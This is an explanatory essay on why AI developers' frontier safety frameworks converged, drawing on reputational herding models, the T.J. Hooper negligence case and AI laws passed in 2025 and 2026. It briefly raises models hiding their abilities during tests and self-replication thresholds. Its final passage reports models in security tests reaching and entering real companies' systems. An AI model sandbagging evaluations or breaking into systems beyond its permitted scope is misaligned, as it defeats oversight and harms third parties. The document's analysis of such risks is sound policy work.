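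Whoever evaluates a public manager usually has less information than a company board. There is no share price and often no similar office for a fair comparison, so a superior may learn little about a decision beyond whether it went wrong and whether the manager took the usual steps. Taking those steps then protects the manager even if no other office failed. Courts sometimes treat customary practice similarly.

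### A common shock or a common choice

Most of the evidence on chief executives concerns shocks outside their control. A fall in the oil price hurts every oil company, whatever its managers decided that year, so a board can fairly discount that effect when judging its chief executive. But when companies lose money because their managers all made the same choice, the same adjustment excuses the managers for losses they caused.

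Suppose ten chemical companies must each decide whether to build a plant for a new product, and then demand for the product collapses. Every company that built a plant loses 30 and every company that did not loses 5, so the decision to build cost 25. If only one company built, the average loss is 7.5, and that company is 22.5 below the average. If nine built, the average loss is 27.5, and each of the nine is only 2.5 below it. A board that compares its company with the average will therefore see hardly any of the 25 if most of the other companies made the same mistake.

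If all ten companies built, the board will see nothing wrong when it compares its own company's results with the average, and it may decide that the whole industry was unlucky. It could learn more by asking what each company knew before it built. If one company had stayed out, the board could also use that company's results for the comparison instead of the average. The nine builders would then look 25 points worse, so each has a reason to hope that nobody stays out.

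A board can protect the builders in this way without being lenient, by judging them against the industry average, which is sensible for shocks that nobody chose. Chevalier and Ellison's young fund managers were like the lone builder, since their employers could compare an unusual portfolio with many ordinary ones. Most industry studies can't separate bad luck, like the oil company's, from a mistake that everybody made, because the industry's average return falls either way.

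## 2023 to 2025: AI developers adopt similar safety frameworks

By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which AI capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. If the approach they share has a serious flaw, each developer will be able to say that the other eleven took the same approach. They could end up like the nine chemical companies, whose shared mistake hardly showed when each was compared with the industry average.

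Each developer with a framework has at least one safety lead, a person who decides or recommends which safety practices the developer adopts. Safety leads may have copied one another to protect themselves from blame, but they may also have had better reasons to make similar choices.

### Who published first

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked out the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 and discussed it with several parties. Under the definition in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models, or building more capable ones, until those protections improve. METR thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to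 be insufficient.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In remarks for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company published its policy because it wanted all developers of the most advanced models to adopt one.

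OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the deadline as a summit in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, followed in July 2024.

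Many of the others waited for the deadline. Meta published its framework and xAI a draft in February 2025, and by March METR's (2025) comparison also covered Cohere and Nvidia. Four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, but not all twenty kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve published frameworks as that comparison, and six signatories that have published nothing. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

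Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before they had promised anything in Seoul. Most of the other developers were keeping a public promise, so a safety lead who doubted the approach would still have had to produce a document. The twelve frameworks are therefore weaker evidence for the approach than twelve independent expert opinions would be, because a later framework adds little evidence if the developer would have published it whatever its safety lead thought.

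### What the frameworks share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve frameworks include each of nine elements. In the table, model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Elicitation means trying hard enough during tests to bring out a model's best possible performance.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
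|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 | none |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
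| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42. The count somewhat exaggerates the agreement because the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) set out what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common. Later editions therefore measure how closely newcomers resemble those three, and the table would not show a newcomer's original idea.

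The elements that appear in every framework are also relatively easy for a developer to promise. A developer that commits to stopping development could lose its place in the market, and four developers left that commitment out. Some developers leaving it out would make sense if they cared more about appearing to have a standard policy than about its content. But Cohere and Naver may also have had less reason than OpenAI to plan for stopping, if their models were further from the dangerous levels.

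The frameworks differ more in their details. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six of the twelve cover automated AI research. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its own in April 2025. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Frameworks that seem to have the same threshold can still differ. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at models that could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic compares the model's help with what a person could find online in 2023, while OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. A model that adds something to the 2021 tools but nothing to the 2023 resources would cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

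Two changes look more like one developer following another. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Such models would instead prompt further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. Six months later, OpenAI also demoted self-replication to a list of research subjects and made AI self-improvement one of its three main categories.

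OpenAI's safety leads may have copied Anthropic's, or the two teams may have reached the same conclusion independently while studying the same problem. The companies gave somewhat different reasons. Anthropic had decided that the self-replication abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards, while OpenAI thought that nobody yet understood well enough how such abilities would cause severe harm.

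### The safety lead as a manager in the 1990 model

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Anthropic's safety lead would be manager A, who decides first, and the safety lead of any later adopter would be manager B. B's signal is what he knows about his company's models that outsiders do not. He may know how much help an unreleased model gave in a biology test, how hard the testers tried, or how quickly they got around a safeguard.

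Able safety leads probably make the same mistakes as one another, which is an assumption of the reputational herding model. They read the same research and test similar AI models with similar methods. If an AI model could hide its abilities during tests, for example, it might deceive even the best safety leads.

As in the model, some of the people who evaluate a safety lead never see his signal. Other employers, journalists and most regulators see only the framework, a published summary of the tests and any incident that becomes public. Developers may shorten even the summary to protect trade secrets or security.

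Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in late 2025, staff compile a report on each comprehensive test of a model for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The two then decide together whether the model is safely below the thresholds. If they want to release it, they must first show the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

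A safety lead who prefers an unusual practice can therefore show his boss the evidence for it, which B cannot do. If the practice fails, the boss will know why the lead chose it and may have approved it. The lead should therefore have less reason to copy his peers to protect his reputation with this boss than with his next employer, who knows only that something went wrong.

For most decisions, nobody will ever learn who was right. A weak test looks adequate if no attacker exploits the model. If a developer uses a strict test and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell whether the test prevented one or wasted money. Usually only failures get attention, which makes the standard practice more attractive.

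Suppose the standard test misses a dangerous capability in 2 of every 100 releases, and a safety lead has designed a better test that misses it in only 1 of 100. She gets no credit for the attacks her test prevents. In the worked example of the 1990 model, a shared mistake lowered a manager's reputation by 0.04 and a lone mistake lowered it by 0.37. If the same figures apply to her, her expected loss per release is 2 per cent of 0.04, or 0.0008, with the standard test and 1 per cent of 0.37, or 0.0037, with her own. Her test would have to miss about one-ninth as often as the standard one to be equally safe for her career.

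Anthropic's decision to move first fits the model less well. A first mover has nobody to share the blame with, so Anthropic took more of a risk in 2023 than the developers that followed. But its safety lead also had some protection from blame. METR had already recommended such policies, and Anthropic had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. If the levels had proved a bad idea, Anthropic could have said it had borrowed them from a respected field.

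In other ways the model hardly fits. There are only a dozen developers, and their safety leads can ask one another what they think, while B has to guess A's signal from her choice. Developers also revise their policies repeatedly, so a safety lead who copied a weak practice in 2024 could drop it in 2025. A has no interest in what B does, but Anthropic wanted other developers to copy it, and METR was promoting the policies to everyone. Finally, a framework carries a company's name. The *Grading Rubric* says that many AI companies want to look responsible, but this concerns the company's reputation, which can improve even if nobody knows who drafted the policy.

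### What supported the capability threshold when it spread

Most of the frameworks centre on capability thresholds and testing before release. The developer describes a dangerous ability, tests each important new model for it, and adds safeguards if the model has it or comes too close.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins with automated tests, and OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies with human volunteers. Anthropic must fully assess a model if it is much more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements have accumulated. The testers must then make the case that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, and if they can't, Anthropic treats the model as though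 it has reached one.

A safety lead with no worries about her career could easily favour this practice. Nobody can run a trial in which half of all developers skip the tests to see whether more catastrophes follow, but the argument for testing is good even without much data. Testing a model before release is a small burden compared with the harm of a serious attack, and a model that can't help with a weapon doesn't need the safeguards meant for one that can.

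There was less evidence for particular thresholds. When most of the developers made their promise in Seoul, only three frameworks existed and the oldest was eight months old. Later that year, the *Grading Rubric* warned that scientific evidence for the frameworks would often not exist yet, and that attempts to connect test results with what people could do in the real world were still at an early stage. It counted agreement among experts as only weak evidence, partly because the experts might be biased.

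Anthropic had already found problems with the first version of its framework. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul promise, it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was safe, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off false alarms. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that three months left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic said it had set the old self-replication threshold to have one to work with while it learned more about the threats. In a footnote about biological and similar weapons, it wrote, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

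These admissions make it hard to believe that every later adopter had independent evidence for drawing its line in a similar place. But they don't show that anyone acted against their own evidence, as B does. A safety lead with no strong view about where the line belongs can sensibly borrow one from people who have thought about it longer, which is closer to an information cascade.

A year later the justification was still incomplete. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five frameworks with international standards for managing risk. They found that developers seldom explained why they chose their thresholds or related them to the likelihood and severity of harm. It was also unclear whether a threshold for cyberattacks represented the same level of risk as one for biological weapons.

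Aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tentatively suggests that AI developers set one threshold at a chosen yearly risk before any safeguards, and a lower one at a hundredth of that. If the first were 1 in 10,000, the second would be 1 in a million.

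Collman, Rogero and Brewer made the harshest criticism. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but they were giving their own views. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they reviewed five frameworks, including OpenAI's from 2023 but not its replacement, and found that none provided for estimating probabilities. They argued that a developer should estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers it hasn't thought of, and halt if the risk exceeds the benefits.

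Critics also objected that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since a more skilled user may later get more out of it. OpenAI agrees and treats its test results as a lower bound. Anthropic's rule that testers must show a model is safe partly answers this objection, but it still depends on people recognising when their own argument is weak.

Microsoft defended thresholds stated in words as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. A figure for the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues replied that a guess is still worth publishing because other people can then criticise it. That argument is persuasive as long as readers don't mistake the guess for a measurement.

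Collman and colleagues suspect that developers leave out the numbers because honest ones would frighten investors and politicians. If that is right, developers would leave them out even without copying one another. If only one developer published a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would look more dangerous than rivals that had published nothing, even if their risks were higher, like Rajan's banker who admits a loss in an ordinary year. Each developer would prefer to wait until the others had published, even if safety leads weren't worried about how others judged their ability.

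Anthropic's first policy included a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. According to Collman and colleagues, no other framework had anything similar, and Anthropic later dropped the promise, which made its policy more like the others. Being the only developer to make the promise may have become less comfortable or more expensive, or Anthropic may have changed its mind for some other reason.

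### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a shorter version of these terms. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this part of the update.

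Anthropic had a similar clause earlier. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was broader. It applied if a rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk from its models would be small, but it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

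Both clauses concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose strict safeguards on a developer's model reduce the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but drive away some customers. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers switch to it, and the chance returns to 2 per cent whether or not the first developer keeps its safeguards, which still drive away customers. Real attackers would not all switch so easily, but the safeguards achieve less when switching is easier.

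The clauses follow from competition, because a rival's conduct affects both the benefit and the cost of a safeguard. A developer would weigh these effects even if nobody knew who had written its policy. The clauses resemble the bank rescues in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model in this respect. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it likewise described the reason as a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do.

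Concern for reputation may even discourage a company from using its clause. A safety lead who wanted to avoid standing out would prefer to weaken a safeguard quietly, but OpenAI would have to announce the change and Anthropic would have to tell the public how dangerous AI had become. But a safety lead who did use the clause could say that the company had published the rule in advance.

If several developers adopt clauses of this type, the least careful one could set the standard for the rest. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 10 and a newcomer arrives with strength 2. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires a developer to remain more protective than its rival, would let all three drop to 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on OpenAI's own assessment. Anthropic's clause did not include a promise to remain more protective than the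 rival.

A rival's conduct can also affect ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers dangerous models that other companies have already released. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On one reading, a model would not reach those thresholds if it offered attackers only what another company's model already offers.

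### Other reasons for similar frameworks

The documents could be alike even if no safety lead had ever thought about blame. METR offers developers help with their policies and has published example drafts, though it does not present these as recommendations. Companies that start from the same drafts tend to produce documents with the same headings. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI report in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A company with nine months to write its first policy on an unfamiliar subject would copy even if it weren't trying to share blame.

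The Seoul commitments explain the timing of the frameworks better than reputation does. They also explain some of the content, because they list what a framework should contain. More recently, laws have begun to require some of the same elements.

Companies also exchange views directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were early members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published its own list of what a framework should contain. Anthropic says it chose which capabilities to worry about partly on the basis of conversations through the Forum, along with commissioned research, forecasts and advice from outside experts. In the model's terms, these safety leads are sharing their signals, so their choices would converge even if each of them cared only about safety.

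People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and promote the first responsible scaling policies in 2023, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. A safety lead who brings a practice from a previous employer may know from experience how well it works, but an outsider comparing the two companies' documents would see only that they match.

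A common format is useful in itself because graders and regulators can compare companies more easily when each has named its thresholds and described its tests. The rival-conduct clauses also depend on this disclosure, since OpenAI can't confirm that another developer lacks comparable safeguards unless it can find out what safeguards that developer has. The format becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, though this is a better reason to use similar headings than to set similar thresholds.

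Shared evidence would lead developers to similar frameworks without any copying, as the flour mill's price list does for the bakers' prices in the bakery example. By early 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, and that one of them was close to being able to help novices. Anthropic had tested how much its models helped people with no experience. Results like these would worry any safety lead, whatever his peers were doing. But they came after the first frameworks, so they can better explain why developers kept a threshold for biological weapons than why they first adopted one.

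Together, these explanations account for most of what the twelve documents have in common. Reputational herding could still have influenced choices that no other factor determined, such as how demanding a test should be or how close to a threshold a model may come. Developers don't publish most of those choices in enough detail for outsiders to compare them.

### What safety leads have revealed about their motives

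The best first-hand evidence on incentives comes from Anthropic and concerns cost. Williams and Freund report that the company argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A safety lead in that position is under pressure to interpret the evidence as falling short of the threshold, whether or not any other company has a framework.

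The 2023 statements describe motives other than sharing blame. METR wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and Anthropic wanted its competitors to adopt similar policies. These motives can explain why Anthropic went first, but they aren't evidence of what motivated a safety lead at the ninth or tenth company. Official statements also don't usually reveal that an employee preferred something else.

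Former employees might be more candid. Collman and colleagues mention the departure of the most worried staff as a sign of commercial pressure on the developers. But people who resign over weak safeguards have usually argued with their bosses, while those who copy their peers for protection stay in their jobs and don't voice their doubts. Former employees' complaints are therefore better evidence about competition than about herding.

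No published survey or interview study appears to test whether safety leads adopted a practice they thought inferior because it was easier to defend. The survey of 950 public managers included almost exactly this question, which a researcher could put to safety leads anonymously. But with only a dozen frameworks, there would be few people to ask, and many of them would be easy to identify from their answers. A developer could learn more by having its safety leads write down their preferred thresholds and tests before they see anyone else's, then comparing these drafts with what it publishes.

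## Common practice as a legal defence, up to the AI laws of 2025 and 2026

If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims may sue the developer, and a judge or jury will evaluate its safety practices. In the United States the victims would probably claim negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to an article in Lawfare, AI developers already owe this care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. A developer whose tests missed the danger could defend itself by arguing that its rivals used the same tests.

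Lawyers call the usual practice of a trade its custom. In negligence law, following custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find that the whole trade was careless. A well-known American case on this point concerns two tugboats.

### The T.J. Hooper

On 7 March 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal towards New York and New England. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last port of refuge before New York, in fair weather. A gale caught them off Atlantic City the next day. The last barge in each tow leaked and its pumps failed. Both barges sank on 10 March, after their crews had got off.

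Four other tugs, each towing three loaded barges, had set out the same afternoon, and all four sheltered at the breakwater. The trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931), wrote that three of their masters had picked up radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds. Two of the three also admitted that seeing other tugs head for shelter had influenced them. They had good reason to copy, because another master's decision to shelter was evidence about the weather, just as the first buyers' contracts were evidence about the mills in the bakery example.

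The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but the sets belonged to the masters and neither worked properly. The master of the Montrose said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts. No statute required radios on tugs of this kind, so Coxe relied largely on custom. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe found that their use was almost universal, which meant that the two tugs had fallen behind the rest of their trade.

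The tugs' owner appealed and lost again, but Judge Learned Hand saw the facts differently. In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) found that only one company had equipped its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. The owner had done what most of its competitors did, but Hand still held it responsible, because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of some dangers. He agreed that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts must in the end decide what care requires.

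Hand added that some precautions are so important that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else does. He did not need this claim to decide the case, because some tugs had working radios and others did not. He could therefore say that the users were right and the others "too slack". The tugs' owner shared the loss with the barges' owner, because the barges had been unfit for the voyage.

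### How the rule limits shared blame

The employers in the 1990 model judge ability, whereas a court decides whether the defendant should have taken a particular precaution. The answer can be the same however many others left it out. In a later case, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent on average. Suppose a radio costs 100 dollars a year and halves a tug's yearly chance of losing a barge and cargo worth 40,000 dollars, from 1 per cent to 0.5. The radio saves 200 dollars a year on average, so by this test an owner who goes without one is careless even if fifty others do the same.

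One company that takes the precaution can also spoil the defence for everyone else. The nine chemical companies in the earlier example looked blameless until the board compared them with the one that had not built a plant. Hand made a similar comparison in his ruling with the shipping line that supplied radios.

Following custom still helps a defendant. A jury can reasonably consider that a device nobody in the trade uses may be too expensive or may not work. The injured person then has to persuade jurors that a whole industry was wrong, whereas a company that departed from custom must explain its choice without that support. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes a South Carolina appeals court that called evidence of industry standards and customs "often highly probative". A federal court in Florida admitted advisory guidelines as evidence without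 treating them as conclusive.

Suppose every dangerous capability that a test misses leads to a lawsuit. A developer that used the standard test loses 30 per cent of these lawsuits, and one that used an unusual test loses 60 per cent. The safety lead's better test in the previous section missed a dangerous capability in 1 release out of 100, against 2 for the standard test. With either test, her employer would lose a lawsuit over 6 releases in every 1,000. It would therefore have no legal reason to prefer the standard test, though that test would still be safer for her own reputation.

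Unlike the employers in the 1990 model, juries can also learn what a manager privately thought, because an injured person's lawyers can usually demand a company's internal documents. If a safety lead wrote in a memo that the standard test was missing a dangerous capability and the company used the test anyway, the jury may read the memo.

Knowledge of this kind matters most for punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. Courts have tended to treat compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists exceptions. One manufacturer followed the standards while resisting safer designs for economic reasons, and another knew of a remaining danger but neither fixed it nor warned people. Defensive decisions like those the public managers reported are therefore legally risky if anyone wrote down which option seemed better.

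This makes it riskier for a company to act against its own evidence, as B does. But it also gives the company a reason to discourage its safety lead from writing down her doubts or running tests that might raise them. Her interests may differ from the company's, because a memo would show that she had warned it. The company would normally pay any damages, so the law influences her mainly through what her employer wants.

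### Whether voluntary standards already count

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned a device that anyone could buy. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer may be a published standard on what precautions to take. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards but can't enforce them itself. If the argument is right, a developer that ignored NIST's advice could lose a lawsuit even if all its rivals had ignored it too.

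A few months earlier, Choi (2025), who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, had given reasons to doubt this in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*. He argues that NIST's frameworks can't supply an objective standard of care because they don't prescribe particular conduct. The AI framework tells organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks, but leaves them to choose the measurements and thresholds. Almost any company can therefore claim to follow it without changing what it does. Choi thinks that adopting such a framework usually means writing documents to justify existing practices. He also considers whether ignoring a framework could count as carelessness, but finds no clear evidence that companies that don't comply have worse results.

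NIST once tried to write firmer software standards. In the two decades from the mid-1960s, it issued more than 120 standards for federal computing, nearly all of which it has since withdrawn. It did well with narrow subjects such as data formats and encryption. On broader subjects, such as how to test software, experts did not agree, and NIST could recommend little more than that each supplier write its own testing plan. AI safety is in a similar position. Judge Hand could say that a tug needed a radio because a working radio plainly did its job, but a judge would struggle to name an equivalent safeguard for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

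Choi's objection is strongest against very general documents. Developers are more specific in their own frameworks, where they name dangerous capabilities and promise to test for them, so a jury could more easily decide whether they had kept their word. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal policies and public statements as the standard it failed to meet. A safety lead who promises an unusual precaution gives future plaintiffs another statement to cite, so she has a reason to promise only what other developers promise, even if she intends to do more.

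Copying would be safer still if courts judged AI developers as they usually judge doctors in malpractice cases, by the profession's customary care rather than by reasonable care. Choi's *AI Malpractice* asks whether people who build AI models should have to meet such a professional standard. Custom doesn't always protect doctors, though. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later decisions that cite Hand, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case from Washington state. Eye doctors there did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the court decided that it could set the standard itself and hold the doctors negligent.

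### What the new laws reward

Legislators can change the legal weight of industry custom, but some of the new laws on advanced AI only require developers to disclose how they use it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. According to Fryc, they must also disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to disclose how they "handle" outside standards.

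These clauses reward neither copying peers nor proving that a measure works. A safety lead with evidence against a common practice can explain in the framework why her company departs from it, and after an accident that explanation would be better evidence of care than silence. But the duty to comply makes it safer to promise a practice that several rivals already use than a new method that may turn out to be impractical.

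The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, reports that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit. The final law left out this requirement. Illinois included one in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. By July, the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The bill covers developers of large models with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an outside auditor every year, whose work must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls, and describes any material deviation and the reason for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

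An audit of this kind checks whether a developer does what the law and its own framework require. A developer that follows an unusual framework should pass, and one whose standard framework doesn't work may pass too. If a safety lead departed from her company's framework because new evidence counted against it, the auditor would have to record her reason, which would give her some protection.

Auditors may still push developers to adopt similar practices. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards. An auditor without a clear standard will probably compare each client with the others, and may ask more questions of one that differs.

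Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their legal duties. Meta declined to sign the code. Developers that don't rely on it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. The code also states that other methods may achieve equal or better safety. A safety lead with strong contrary evidence can therefore justify a different method, but she has to prove her case to a regulator, while a developer that follows the code has less to explain.

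Other laws protect a defendant that follows a recognised framework. Fryc reports that Texas gives AI developers an affirmative defence for complying with NIST's framework or a similar one, which means they can win even if the other side proves its case. Choi describes a 2018 Ohio law that gives businesses similar protection when customers sue them over data breaches. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield developers from product liability if, among other things, they tested their systems in line with "industry best practices".

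If Choi is right that almost anyone can claim to follow NIST's framework, the Texas defence mainly rewards paperwork. The proposed shields reward copying more directly. Under such a shield, a safety lead with a better test would do well to run the standard test too, because her company could lose its protection without it. Running both costs more, and doesn't help if her evidence is that the standard test does harm, for example by persuading managers to drop other safeguards once a model has passed.

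### What California signed in September 2026

California also considered a legal defence for AI developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows successive versions of the bill. In one, private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have had an affirmative defence if the model injured someone or damaged property. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The legislature then removed the presumption too.

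Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no defence or presumption for meeting a standard. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Custom has had much the same status since Hand's ruling. The developer can be more confident that the jury will hear about the audit, but the jury can still decide that the standard was too weak. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable, and the law doesn't require audits.

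The changes to the bill also affected what an audit would show. The draft the committee analysed in July provided for an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". Independent experts could have proposed such standards to a new state commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to judge AI systems in every industry. The signed law has no commission or advanced standard. It defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law.

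This moved the bill away from rewarding measures that work. Under the July draft, an outside expert who thought a developer's unusual test was better than the usual one could have asked the state to recognise the unusual test as a standard. Under the signed law, an auditor may confirm that a developer follows its testing procedure without checking whether the test detects anything.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reported that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The law may address part of the trade associations' complaint about auditors. But it concerns who may carry out an audit, so it gives a developer no particular reason to copy its rivals or depart from them.

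Much will depend on the standards California identifies. Its Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. The agency must consider existing standards and best practices, including those published by AI companies, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A safety lead who distrusts a common practice could send an engineer to argue against it before it becomes part of a standard, but many other members of the group would work for companies that already follow it.

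## 2026: failures, pauses and pledges among AI developers

A herding manager ignores his own evidence once a peer has acted. In 2026, AI developers made enough public decisions that outsiders can compare some of those decisions with what the developer knew at the time and what its rivals had just done. Outsiders can also examine a shared failure, because four developers had nearly the same accident in security tests that one contractor had built for all of them.

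### February: Anthropic qualifies its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. A policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 weakened this promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

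Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. A safety lead's concern for her reputation could also explain it. If Anthropic had paused alone and no disaster had followed, nobody could have known whether the pause had prevented one, and she would have been responsible for the company falling behind.

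Anthropic may not have moved towards its peers. Most of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 included conditions for halting development, although OpenAI's also had a clause about rivals' conduct.

The two explanations would imply different decisions if Anthropic had a large lead and inadequate safeguards, because its new condition concerns how good its rivals' models are. A company that worried only about competition would then pause even if no other developer had ever done so, while a safety lead who feared standing out would look for a reason not to pause.

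### One contractor and four developers

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems. The model attacks a made-up company inside a simulated network, which usually has no connection to the internet. Outside firms build some of these simulations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a small company in Tel Aviv.

In the spring of 2026, some of Irregular's simulations accidentally had internet access. In a few runs, the models found real companies online and entered their systems, usually mistaking them for part of the exercise.

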